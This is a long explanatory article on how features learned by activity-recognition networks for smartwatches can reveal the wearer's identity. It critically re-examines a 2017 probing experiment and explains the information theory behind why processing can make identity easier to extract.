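# Privacy leakage from features learned for wearable activity recognition

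## How activity recognition turns movement into learned features

Activity recognition means working out what a person is doing from sensor signals, most often from motion sensors in a watch or phone or on a strap. Smartwatches use it to count steps and workout repetitions and to analyse sleep, according to the survey *Past, Present, and Future of Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition using Wearables* (Haresamudram, Tang and colleagues, 2024).

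A watch might turn every few seconds of movement into a list of a few hundred numbers, called features, and send the list to a company's server, where a second program works out whether the person was walking, running or sitting. The sensor readings stay on the watch, and the watch sends no name with the features, which are meant only for tracking steps and exercise. The privacy question is whether the company, or anyone else who gets hold of the features, can work out whose they are.

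### From movement to windows

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, in metres per second squared or in multiples of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. A gyroscope measures how fast the device rotates about three axes, in degrees per second. *Deep Learning for Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that both usually take tens to hundreds of readings a second. Because of gravity, the accelerometer in a watch at rest still registers about 1 *g*, and the watch's tilt can be worked out from how that 1 *g* is divided among the axes. With both sensors running at 50 readings a second, a watch produces 300 numbers a second, or a little over a million an hour.

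Programs can tell almost nothing about an activity from a single reading, so they cut the stream into windows, short stretches that they classify as one unit. Successive windows often overlap. A window has to be long enough to hold a step or two and short enough that the person is mostly doing one thing. There is no standard length. *Inertia-1* (Xu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared windows of 10 seconds, 30 seconds, 60 seconds and two hours on tasks ranging from recognising activities to predicting disease.

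For most of the field's history, people chose by hand how to summarise a window. Haresamudram and colleagues list the usual hand-made features: the mean and variance of each channel (one axis of one sensor), the correlation between channels, the energy of the signal and the entropy of its frequencies. Another family of features describes how the readings are distributed by sorting the values in the window and recording those at fixed ranks. All of these take little computation, and an engineer can say what each one represents. The mean of an accelerometer axis mostly reflects how the wrist was tilted, and the variance how vigorously it moved. But finding a good set took a lot of trial and error, and a set that worked in one application often did poorly in another.

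Learned features come from a neural network instead. The network starts with arbitrary weights, and training adjusts them until its output matches the activity labels on the example windows. This approach generally recognises activities better, but it needs many labelled examples. Because nobody decides what each number should measure, the designer of the watch in the example cannot look up what the 217th number stands for, or simply read off what the watch is sending.

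### One window through a small network

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks On Multichannel Time Series For Human Activity Recognition*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) published a network small enough to follow by hand. Iwasawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2017) reused the design in *Privacy Issues Regarding the Application of DNNs to Activity-Recognition using Wearables* and found that a simple classifier identified the wearer far more often from learned features than from the raw signal.

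Yang and colleagues used recordings of three people going about a breakfast routine, with 113 sensor channels read 30 times a second. Each window covers one second, which gives a grid of 113 channels by 30 readings, and the next window starts only three readings later. The network assigns each window to one of 18 classes, such as opening the fridge, drinking from a cup, or a "null" class for everything irrelevant.

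Each filter in the first layer is a row of five weights that slides along one channel. At each position, the network multiplies each of the five readings by the corresponding weight and adds the products. For example, a filter with the weights −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 detects a rise. It gives 1.1 on the rising readings 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6 and −1.1 on the same readings in reverse. Training sets the weights, so the filters come to detect whatever patterns help separate the activities. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative result with zero, and pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so shifting a peak by a fraction of a second makes little difference.

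Leaving aside some squashing and normalising steps that do not change the sizes, the window passes through these stages:

| Stage | Shape | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 113 channels × 30 readings | 3,390 |
| 50 filters of length 5, ReLU | 50 × 113 × 26 | 146,900 |
| Pooling | 50 × 113 × 13 | 73,450 |
| 40 filters of length 5, ReLU | 40 × 113 × 9 | 40,680 |
| Pooling | 40 × 113 × 3 | 13,560 |
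| 20 filters of length 3, ReLU | 20 × 113 × 1 | 2,260 |
| Fully connected layer | 400 | 400 |
| Activity output | 18 | 18 |

The network processes each channel separately until the fully connected layer. Each of that layer's 400 outputs is a weighted sum of all 2,260 values it receives, so this layer is the first to combine channels, for example the movement of an arm with that of the back. These 400 numbers are the feature vector. The last layer computes a score for each of the 18 activities, also as a weighted sum, and the softmax function turns the scores *s* into probabilities. The probability of activity *k* is exp(*s*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all 18 activities.

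The encoder is everything that turns the window into the feature vector. In the notation of *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019), an encoder *E* maps an input *x* to features *z* = *E*(*x*), and a classifier *C* maps *z* to the prediction. The watch in the example runs *E* and the server runs *C*. An engineer could also split the network at an earlier layer and have the watch send that layer's output instead.

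### Why the wearer can show in the features

Two people who walk down the same corridor produce different windows of sensor data. Leg length affects the rhythm of their steps, weight and shoes affect the jolt of each footfall, and strength affects how steadily they lift a full kettle. Habit determines which hand they use and how far their arms swing. Some people also wear the strap loose. Chen and colleagues treat this variety as a technical problem, because a program trained on some people must also work for others who move differently. The same differences can also help someone identify the wearer.

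Training a network to give everyone's walking the same label makes its outputs roughly alike across people, but can leave differences between people in the feature vector. The training objective (the loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct activity. It depends on the 400 features only through the 18 scores, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which leaves 17 independent quantities. A feature vector can therefore shift in at least 383 independent directions without changing the predicted activity or the loss. Two people's walking windows can lie far apart along those directions while the network classifies both correctly.

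So the loss has no term that rewards or penalises telling wearers apart. Learning differences between people may even help indirectly. If some people in the training data walk with a long, slow arm swing and others with a short, quick one, the network can recognise walking well with one detector for each style, and the feature vector then records which detector was active. This argument shows only that the features could contain information about identity. Measurements are needed to show how much they contain in a usable form.

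### Measuring it with a probe

To test what information the features contain, researchers train a separate classifier on them, called a probe. They freeze the encoder, run it on windows from known wearers, train the probe on some of the resulting vectors and test it on the rest. The probe is often a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the features for each wearer and picks the wearer with the highest sum. User-classification accuracy is the share of test windows for which the probe picks the right wearer.

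Suppose ten people contribute 50 test windows each. Random guessing would get about 50 of the 500 right, so the chance level is 10%. A probe that gets 300 right has a user-classification accuracy of 60%, six times chance. The same accuracy would be only slightly above chance with two people (50%), but far above it with a thousand (0.1%). Unequal amounts of data also shift the baseline. If one of the ten people supplied 200 of the 500 windows, always guessing that person would score 40% without using the features. Song and Shmatikov therefore use the most common label as their baseline for guessing.

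In the breakfast recordings, consecutive windows share 27 of their 30 time steps. If a researcher assigns windows to training and testing at random, the test set will contain near-copies of the training examples, and the probe's accuracy can be far too high. Haresamudram and colleagues warn about this dependence between windows for activity recognition in general, and the warning applies at least as strongly to identifying the wearer. If a linear probe fails, weighted sums of the features are not enough to identify the wearer, but a more flexible classifier might still succeed.

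### Encoders trained without activity labels

The network in the table learned from labelled windows, which are scarce. According to Haresamudram and colleagues, someone usually has to film the participants and annotate the recording afterwards, so public datasets often contain only a few hours of data from 10 to 20 people. Unlabelled recordings are plentiful. Xu and colleagues assembled 18.2 million hours from more than 115,000 people. Self-supervised pretraining, the newer way to obtain an encoder, trains the network on such recordings with a task that needs no labels, typically filling in parts of the signal that the researchers have hidden.

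In *TransfHAR*, Bradshaw, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained an encoder for smartwatches on pooled wrist recordings of 381 people. They cut the recordings into windows of 2.56 seconds, divided each channel into pieces of four readings and hid 65% of the pieces. The encoder processed the remaining pieces, a second network reconstructed the whole window, and the loss was the squared error on the hidden pieces. After pretraining, they froze the encoder, which turns each window into 384 numbers. In the accelerometer-only version, a window also contains 384 numbers (128 readings on each of three axes), so the features are no shorter than the signal they replace.

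The researchers then trained a linear probe on these features to recognize activities that had not appeared in pretraining, such as snapping the fingers or stirring. Ten participants each performed seven new activities. With five example windows per activity, under 13 seconds of movement, the probe reached 86.7% balanced accuracy, which weights each activity equally. So a probe on such features can extract information that nobody planned for when training the encoder. The pretraining task also gives some reason to expect the features to include personal traits, since a missing piece of someone's arm swing is easier to fill in from features that capture how that person swings an arm. Measuring how easily those traits can be extracted would require a test with wearers' names as the labels.

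### What an attacker needs, and what they can learn

Splitting a network between a device and a server is an established design, and some engineers have proposed it as a privacy protection because the raw input never leaves the device. Song and Shmatikov describe what an attacker needs to defeat this protection. The attacker sees the feature vector but not the window of movement data that produced it. The attacker also has some labelled examples, which in this setting are windows of movement labelled with the names of the people of interest, and can run the encoder on chosen inputs without knowing its weights. The attacker passes the examples through the encoder, trains a probe on the resulting vectors and applies it to the observed vector. A company that sells the watch already has the encoder, and it may well have labelled examples from customers who used the product under their own names.

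To name a wearer in this way, the attacker needs a list of known people. In closed-set identification, the attacker knows that the wearer is on the list, so the probe only has to pick the best match. In open-set identification, the wearer may not be on the list, so the attacker must also decide whether any match is good enough.

People can be harmed even when they aren't named. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. The draft defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. It refines three questions from *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) by the Article 29 Working Party, an earlier EU advisory body: whether someone can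 single out an individual, link records about the same individual, or infer information about an individual.

Linkage means establishing that two records come from the same person, even if that person's identity is unknown. An attacker does not need a list of names or a probe trained on the people concerned. If one person's feature vectors lie closer to each other than to anyone else's, the attacker can compare distances to match, for instance, an unnamed participant in a health study to an account in a fitness app. If the account includes the person's name, the attacker can then identify the study participant.

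An attacker who wants to identify the wearer needs earlier recordings of that person. Inferring an attribute such as age is easier in this respect, because recordings of other people whose ages are known may be enough.

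## The 2017 experiment comparing raw signals with learned features

Iwasawa and colleagues suspected that a network trained to recognise activities might also learn to tell people apart, without anyone intending it. They trained networks on activity labels alone and measured how often a simple classifier could identify the wearer from the learned features and, for comparison, from the raw signal and two sets of hand-made features. They presented the results at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, along with a countermeasure that trains the encoder to hide the wearer's identity.

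### The recordings

The experiment covers three recognition tasks on two public datasets. One is Opportunity, the source of Yang and colleagues' breakfast recordings. Iwasawa and colleagues used all four of its participants. In a Japanese companion paper, *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations by Adversarial Training*, Iwasawa, Yairi and Matsuo (2017) count 72 sensors on the participants, on objects and around the room.

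Two of the tasks use the Opportunity dataset. The gesture task has the same 18 classes as before (17 short actions and the "null" class). The locomotion task is to sort the same windows into five broad states, such as sitting and walking.

The third task uses USC-HAD, which has more participants and far fewer sensors. Fourteen people each wore one small motion sensor that recorded six channels. They walked forward, left, right, upstairs and downstairs, ran, jumped, sat, stood, slept, and rode a lift up and down.

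| | Opportunity | USC-HAD |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 14 |
| Sensor channels | 113 | 6 |
| Activity classes | 18 (gestures) or 5 (locomotion) | 12 |
| Windows | 57,790 | 172,169 |
| Numbers in one window | 3,390 | 180 |
| Wearers the probe chooses from | 3 | 13 |
| Chance level | 0.333 | 0.077 |

In both datasets, each window holds 30 consecutive readings and starts 15 readings after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share half their data. Opportunity has 30 readings a second, so its 57,790 windows cover about eight hours of movement, or two hours per person.

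### How the identity test worked

The probe chooses from three wearers in Opportunity and thirteen in USC-HAD, one fewer than the number of participants, because the researchers use leave-one-subject-out, which normally tests whether a network can recognise the activities of someone new. They set one participant aside, train the network on everyone else and test its activity recognition on the participant they set aside. They repeat this with a new network for each participant, so Opportunity takes four rounds and USC-HAD fourteen.

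In each round, the identity test used the participants who were not held out. For example, when the fourth participant in Opportunity was held out, the convolutional network was trained on windows from the other three. A window in which the second participant opens the fridge was labeled only "open fridge". A new logistic regression was then trained on the frozen network's 400-number feature vectors, with the same window now labeled "participant 2". If this linear probe scores well, the network's features already separate the participants by flat boundaries.

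For the raw signal, the probe's input is every reading in the window. The simpler of the two hand-made feature sets is the mean and variance of each channel, which gives 226 numbers for Opportunity and 12 for USC-HAD.

The other hand-made set records sorted readings at fixed ranks. It is based on the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), and Iwasawa and colleagues included it because other researchers had recently reported good activity recognition with it. For any value *x*, the ECDF of a channel is the share of readings in the window that are no larger than *x*:

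*F*(*x*) = (number of readings ≤ *x*) / (number of readings)

The features are the values at which this curve reaches a few evenly spaced shares. Take ten accelerometer readings from one axis, sorted by size: 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 *g*. Recording the values at 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% gives 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8. These four ECDF values show that most of the readings are bunched at the low end, with a few large jolts at the top, which the mean of 1.1 and variance of about 0.12 do not show. Like the mean and variance, the ECDF values do not depend on the order of the readings in the window.

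### What the probe could read

These are the user-classification accuracies that Iwasawa and colleagues obtained, with the chance level added:

| Input to the probe | Opportunity, gestures | Opportunity, locomotion | USC-HAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.077 |
| Raw signal | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.100 |
| Mean and variance | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.140 |
| ECDF | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.204 |
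| Network trained on activities | 0.847 | 0.890 | 0.657 |

Only the network's features depend on the task, so the two Opportunity columns have the same values for the raw signal and the hand-made features. Both tasks use the same windows, and computing hand-made features such as the mean doesn't require activity labels.

With the raw signal, the probe did hardly better than guessing. On Opportunity, it identified the right wearer for 35.2% of windows, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among the three wearers. If the wearers contributed unequal numbers of windows, always naming the one with the most data might have done as well. The low score does not mean that the raw signal contains no information about identity, since every other input in the table is derived from the same readings.

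Against that baseline, the network's features look very revealing, but on Opportunity so do the hand-made ones. The mean and variance score within 0.002 of the gesture network. ECDF features reveal the wearer more than either network's features do, with the linear probe getting 86 windows in a thousand wrong, compared with 110 for the locomotion network and 153 for the gesture network. Replacing ECDF features with the network's would therefore have made the wearer slightly harder to identify with that probe. The IJCAI paper describes the network's features as more revealing than the hand-made ones, which does not match its figures for Opportunity.

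On USC-HAD, which has 13 wearers, the probe identifies the right one 65.7% of the time from the network's features, more than three times as often as from ECDF features and more than eight times as often as chance. This is the only one of the three tasks in which the probe does far better with learned features than with hand-made ones.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare between a list of three people and a list of thirteen because chance accuracy differs. It is easier to compare how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score the probe covers. With the network's features, it covers 77% and 84% on the two Opportunity tasks and 63% on USC-HAD. With the hand-made ECDF features, it covers 87% on Opportunity and 14% on USC-HAD. The large gap between the two feature types on USC-HAD therefore comes mostly from the ECDF features, which reveal much less there than on Opportunity, while the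 network's features lose comparatively little.

One likely reason is the number of channels. On Opportunity, the means and variances summarize 113 channels, and a few of those may be enough to tell three people apart. On USC-HAD, the means and variances provide only 12 numbers to tell thirteen people apart. But the datasets also differ in their activities, sensors and number of wearers, and two datasets are too few to show which difference matters most.

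The companion paper provides a rough check on how stable the figures are. Iwasawa and colleagues report the same Opportunity scores there for the raw signal and the hand-made features, but 0.870 for the gesture network and 0.903 for the locomotion network, which are 0.023 and 0.013 higher than in the IJCAI paper. The increase puts the gesture network slightly ahead of the mean and variance, so no conclusion should depend on which of those two scores higher. ECDF features score higher than both networks in both papers.

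In both papers, the locomotion network also reveals more about participants than the gesture network. Perhaps a network that has to separate 17 brief actions has less capacity left to encode personal traits than one that sorts movement into five broad states. With only four participants, the results are weak evidence for this.

### What the network gained in return

If ECDF features were both more revealing and better at recognising activities, the choice between them and a network would be a simple trade. In fact the network was clearly better at the job it was trained for. The companion paper gives activity accuracy on the participant left out of training:

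| Input | Gestures | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 0.639 | 0.619 |
| Mean and variance | 0.698 | 0.744 |
| ECDF | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| Network | 0.772 | 0.796 |

Accuracy weights every window equally, so common classes dominate it. The researchers also used a class-averaged F-score, which balances missed examples against false alarms and gives rare gestures as much weight as common ones. On gestures, the network scored 0.557, against 0.468 for the mean and variance and 0.463 for ECDF. So on Opportunity, the network recognised activities better than ECDF features did and revealed somewhat less about the wearer.

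In the companion paper, Iwasawa and colleagues cared about identity for a different reason. They wanted networks that work for people who supplied no training data. Their example is fall detection. Falls are too rare to collect examples from every user, so the program has to learn from the few people with recorded falls. If a probe can easily tell wearers apart, each person's features occupy their own region, and a classifier trained on some people may fail on a new one. A high probe score can therefore indicate both a privacy problem and a possible obstacle to activity recognition.

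### Four people, all of them known to the network

The experiment is smaller than its number of windows suggests, because windows from the same person are not independent. Leaving out one person in Opportunity leaves around 43,000 windows from three people. If the researchers tested the probe on a fifth of those windows, the test set had about 8,700. A textbook margin of error for a test set of that size is less than one percentage point, but it assumes that the windows are independent.

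The four rounds are not independent, because each participant appears in three of them. If one participant was much taller than the others, or wore the sensors unusually loosely, that person would be easy to pick out in three rounds and would raise the average score for every type of feature. A different four people could have given quite different scores. The USC-HAD result is based on 14 people, which is better but still far fewer than the customers of a watch company.

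The experiment is also limited because the probe identifies people whose recordings trained the network. Someone who buys a watch is normally not in that group, since the company trained the encoder on other people. The network might have learned to detect the particular walking styles in its training data, which would make those participants easier to identify than a stranger. It might also have learned general traits that separate strangers just as well. The participant left out of each round could not settle this, because the researchers used that person's windows only to test activity recognition, and a probe needs data from more than one person to learn to tell people apart.

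### Overlapping windows

Because the windows overlap, the probe's score depends heavily on how the researchers divided them between training and testing. In the companion paper, Iwasawa and colleagues report using 80% of the remaining participants' data for training and 20% for validation, but they do not state whether they assigned windows at random or kept longer stretches of time together. Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo described the same split on the same two datasets in *Stabilizing Adversarial Invariance Induction from Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2020), again without stating how they assigned the windows.

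If the windows were assigned at random, most test windows shared readings with the training data. A window in the middle of a recording has two neighbours, and each shares half its readings. Each neighbour had an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one was there is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. In 64% of cases (0.8²) both were, and then every reading in the test window also appeared in the training data, half in one neighbour and half in the other.

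In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Ploetz (2015) had already measured how this affects activity recognition. They devised a way of dividing the data that avoids the problem and tested it on two datasets. Performance dropped significantly with a variety of features and classifiers, and it dropped most for long, repetitive activities.

This finding matters here because USC-HAD, the dataset with the strongest evidence about learned features, consists largely of such activities. Someone who walks for a minute produces dozens of nearly interchangeable windows. Removing the overlap between windows would not prevent this. Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023) explain in *Too Good To Be True* that consecutive windows of a long activity resemble each other even when they share no readings.

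Tello and colleagues also put numbers on the effect by training the same model twice, once with randomly assigned windows and once with whole groups of windows kept together. These are balanced accuracies for activity recognition:

| Dataset | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 (9 people, body-worn sensors) | 90.9% | 85.5% | Person |
| MHEALTH (10 people, body-worn sensors) | 97.6% | 85.5% | Person |
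| Milan (motion and door sensors in a home) | 92.9% | 60.1% | Date |

MHEALTH is the closest match to the 2017 experiment, since its windows also overlap by half. Grouping by person removes the near-copies, but it also tests the model on people who weren't in its training data, which would lower the score even if no windows overlapped. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) notes that samples from one person tend to be correlated, for various reasons. The 12-point fall on MHEALTH therefore probably overstates the effect of near-copies alone. The Milan figures avoid the change of person, but successive windows there share 29 of their 30 sensor events, far more than in the 2017 experiment.

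The usual remedy in activity recognition, putting all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set, cannot work for an identity probe. The probe is meant to detect the resemblance between one person's windows, and it cannot learn to identify someone who is missing from its training data. The researcher has to split by time instead, for instance by training on each person's recordings from one day and testing on those from another. This would also reduce the part of the probe's accuracy that comes from recognising how a sensor happened to sit during one session.

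It is hard to estimate how much of the 2017 result would hold up in such a test, but near-copies cannot explain all of it. If the researchers divided the windows in the same way for every type of input, the raw signal and ECDF features benefited from near-copies too, yet the raw signal scored close to chance and ECDF features reached only 0.204 on USC-HAD. The network's lead on USC-HAD would then be difficult to attribute to the split alone. The 65.7% figure is less certain and could fall considerably for recordings from a later day.

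In the companion paper, Iwasawa and colleagues mention that they used *k*-nearest neighbours, which gives a window the label of the training windows most similar to it, for the raw signal and both hand-made sets. If this remark also covered the identity scores, the comparison with the network would mix two kinds of classifier. It more likely applied only to the activity results, because with a random split, a nearest-neighbour classifier could have matched many raw test windows to near-copies in the training set and should then have done far better than 0.352.

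The later paper by Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo gives some support to the finding about the network's features, but it does not resolve the concern about the split. The researchers again trained a plain convolutional network on activities, then used a stronger probe, with a hidden layer of 800 units, to identify the wearer. On Opportunity's gesture task, the probe's accuracy was between 0.939 and 0.984, depending on which participant they left out. On USC-HAD it was 0.683, close to the 0.657 of the original experiment. The result is therefore repeatable, at least by the same group on the same recordings.

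### How the comparison entered the surveys

Many readers will know the experiment from the survey by Chen and colleagues, which reports that a simple logistic regression identified the user with 84.7% accuracy from the network's features, but with only 35.2% accuracy from raw sensor data. Both figures are correct and come from Opportunity's gesture task. They give the impression that training the network on activities revealed users' identities that were barely detectable in the raw data.

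The summary leaves out the chance level, so 35.2% looks like a modest success even though it is close to a blind guess among three people. Readers who don't know that there were only three candidates will also find 84.7% more impressive than it is. The most serious omission is the results for hand-made features, which used no neural network. On the same task, the mean and variance of each channel gave 84.9%, and ECDF features gave 91.4%.

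Privacy researchers still draw on both the experiment and the survey. For example, *Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation* (2024) cites both. The USC-HAD results provide the better single comparison for showing that learned features can reveal more than hand-made ones.

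## What the gap between raw signals and learned features means

The network computes its features only from the window, so it cannot add information about the wearer that the window lacks. The figure rises from 35.2% for the raw signal to 84.7% for the features because the network rearranges what the window already contains into a form that a simple classifier can use.

### Processing cannot add information about the wearer

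Information theory gives a measure of how much a window reveals. Let *U* be the wearer, *X* the raw window and *R* = *f*(*X*) the features that an encoder *f* computes from it. Before seeing any data, an attacker's uncertainty about the wearer is the entropy *H*(*U*), in bits. For 13 equally likely wearers it is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. *H*(*U*|*X*) is the average uncertainty that remains after an ideal observer has studied the window, and the mutual information is the difference:

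*I*(*U*;*X*) = *H*(*U*) − *H*(*U*|*X*)

The data processing inequality states that the features cannot have more mutual information with the wearer than the window has:

*I*(*U*;*R*) ≤ *I*(*U*;*X*)

Someone who holds both the window and the features knows exactly as much as someone who holds only the window, since the second person could compute the features. So *I*(*U*;*X*,*R*) = *I*(*U*;*X*). Holding both also gives at least as much information as holding the features alone, so *I*(*U*;*X*,*R*) ≥ *I*(*U*;*R*). Together, these prove the inequality *I*(*U*;*X*) ≥ *I*(*U*;*R*).

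The encoder's weights depend on recordings of people, perhaps including those an attacker wants to name, which can make their windows easier to interpret. The inequality still holds, because it applies to every fixed function and *f* is fixed once training ends. It would fail only if the encoder had another source of information about the wearer, such as an account number or a stored height.

The same argument applies to accuracy. On USC-HAD, a probe on the network's features was right 65.7% of the time, while logistic regression applied directly to the readings was right 10.0% of the time. But anyone with the raw signal and a copy of the encoder could also reach 65.7% by running the encoder and then the probe. On Opportunity, the attacker would not need a network, because computing the ECDF values first gives 91.4%.

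Fano's inequality makes this more precise by converting an error rate into a guaranteed minimum of information. If a probe choosing among *n* wearers has error rate *e*, then

*H*(*U*|*R*) ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*n* − 1)

where *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *e*. For the network's features on USC-HAD, *e* is 0.343 and the right-hand side is 0.93 + 1.23 = 2.16 bits. If all 13 wearers supplied equal numbers of windows, the features contain at least 3.70 − 2.16 = 1.54 bits about the wearer. By the data processing inequality, the raw windows contain at least 1.54 bits too. The same calculation with the raw-signal probe's 10.0% accuracy guarantees only 0.005 bits.

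### Information that a limited observer can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the problem by comparing a photograph of a lion on the savannah with the same image written as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to react.

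Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. It starts from a set *V* of classifiers that the observer is able to use, for example all logistic regressions on a window. *H*ᵥ(*U*|*X*) is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in the set can achieve, where the log loss is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the right wearer. *H*ᵥ(*U*|∅) is the lowest loss without seeing the window at all. The usable information is the difference:

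*I*ᵥ(*X* → *U*) = *H*ᵥ(*U*|∅) − *H*ᵥ(*U*|*X*)

The definition requires that the observer can ignore the window, so usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an RSA-encrypted message and an attacker who knows the public key. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could work out the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But a program that only processes ordinary language gets almost no information from the encrypted version and a great deal from the plain one.

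Researchers describe this in conflicting ways. Xu, Zhao and colleagues write that usable information can grow "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that there is no violation, because features only make existing information more usable. The second description is less confusing here, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which still holds, and does not cover usable information.

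The idea is still developing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and shows that computation can increase the amount of such structure. But such measures do not change the limit on what an attacker with unlimited computing power could learn from a window.

Researchers can estimate usable information by training a probe and subtracting its log loss on test data from *H*(*U*). *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) uses a small neural network as the probe and shows that the result is a lower bound on mutual information. User-classification accuracy is a cruder measure of usable information because it records only whether the probe's top guess was right.

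### Two wearers who differ only in the size of their swing

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Two people swing their arms at the same steady rhythm, and one sensor channel records a sine wave:

*x*(*t*) = *a* sin(*ωt* + *φ*)

The amplitude *a* is 1.0 for wearer A and 1.4 for wearer B. Each window covers a whole number of cycles but can begin at any point in the swing, so every starting phase *φ* is equally likely. Half the windows come from each wearer, which makes the chance level 50%. These are some possible windows, with only four readings per cycle to keep them short:

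| Wearer | Starting phase | Readings | Mean | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0, 1.00, 0, −1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 30° | 0.50, 0.87, −0.50, −0.87 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0° | 0, 1.40, 0, −1.40 | 0 | 0.98 |
| B | 210° | −0.70, −1.21, 0.70, 1.21 | 0 | 0.98 |

To tell two wearers apart, a linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold. For this wave, any such sum has the form *ac* sin(*φ* + *δ*), where *c* and *δ* depend only on the weights. Since *φ* is random, the sum has the same distribution as a single reading, apart from its scale, so thirty readings help this classifier no more than one.

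Suppose we scale the weights so that *c* = 1. The sum then lies between −1.0 and 1.0 for A, and between −1.4 and 1.4 for B. The best rule is to answer "B" when the sum is above 1.0 and "A" otherwise. This gets every window from A right, but it gets a window from B right only when sin(*φ* + *δ*) is above 1/1.4 = 0.714, which is true for arccos(0.714)/π = 24.7% of phases. The accuracy is therefore (100% + 24.7%)/2, or about 62%. Lowering the threshold would misclassify more windows from A than it corrected from B, and raising it would misclassify more windows from B without correcting any from A.

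Logistic regression would not even find this rule. Every window has an upside-down counterpart that is equally likely to come from the same wearer, so reversing the sign of all the weights leaves the average log loss unchanged. Log loss is convex, so the midpoint between the two sets of weights, all zeros, is at least as good as either. Given enough data, logistic regression therefore ignores the window and scores 50%, which means the raw window has zero bits of usable information about the wearer for this classifier.

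Squaring the readings before averaging them distinguishes the two wearers. The average of sin² over whole cycles is ½, so the mean square is *a*²/2, which is 0.50 for A and 0.98 for B regardless of phase. A threshold of 0.74 separates them perfectly. Usable information rises from zero to one bit, the maximum for two equally likely wearers, even though the mean square adds no information to the readings.

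### How a network can measure the size of a swing

A network can get this result without squaring anything. If a ReLU sets the negative half of the sine wave to zero, the average over a full cycle is *a*/π, which is 0.32 for A and 0.45 for B. Without the ReLU, the positive and negative halves would cancel, so both averages would be zero.

Mallat, Zhang and Rochette (2018) analysed the general case in *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks*. When a filter responds to a band of frequencies, its output after the ReLU is the strength of the signal in that band multiplied by a factor that depends only on the phase. This factor averages 1/π over all phases. A set of filters followed by ReLUs and averaging can therefore measure how strongly a person moves at each of several frequencies, regardless of when the window began.

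In the network that Iwasawa and colleagues borrowed, max pooling gives roughly the amplitude of a wave if the neighbourhood contains its crest. The first pooling step covers only two positions, much less than an arm swing, so a single pooled value still depends on the phase. Later layers form weighted sums of many such values, which can average the phase out. Yang and colleagues also describe average pooling, which is closer to the calculation above. The network squashes its values between layers, so its output is not proportional to the amplitude, but larger swings can still produce larger features.

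None of this requires training. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% on the input to 2% after layers with random weights, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. *ROCKET* (2019) describes a method that applies many random filters to a time series and trains only a linear classifier on the results. It matched the most accurate methods of its day. According to *Bake off redux* (2023), the method keeps two numbers per filter, the maximum output and the share of outputs above zero. With logistic regression as the classifier, it is conceptually a convolutional network with one layer of random filters.

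These experiments did not involve identifying people, but the same mechanism could make wearers easier to tell apart. Part of the 2017 gap might therefore appear even in a network that was never trained on activity labels. Measuring that part would require a probe on an untrained encoder.

### Where the advantage of hand-made features comes from

The sine-wave example suggests why the mean and variance revealed so much more than the raw signal on Opportunity. The published table has no separate scores for means and variances, so what follows is an inference from the table, not a result that Iwasawa and colleagues reported.

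The mean of a channel is a linear function of the raw window, with a weight of 1/30 on each of the channel's 30 readings. Logistic regression could in principle do anything with the 3,390 readings that it can do with the 113 means, so the means alone cannot explain why the hand-made features did better. Either the advantage came from the variances, which involve squares of the readings, or something went wrong in fitting the classifier to the raw data.

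The variances are a plausible source. For a sine wave over whole cycles, the variance equals the mean square, so it depends on the amplitude, not the phase. ECDF features behave similarly. Their highest value is close to 1.0 for wearer A and 1.4 for wearer B, wherever the window starts. Hammerla, Kirkham and colleagues (2013) introduced these features for activity recognition in *On preserving statistical characteristics of accelerometry data using their empirical cumulative distribution* and found that they outperformed common alternatives on six public datasets.

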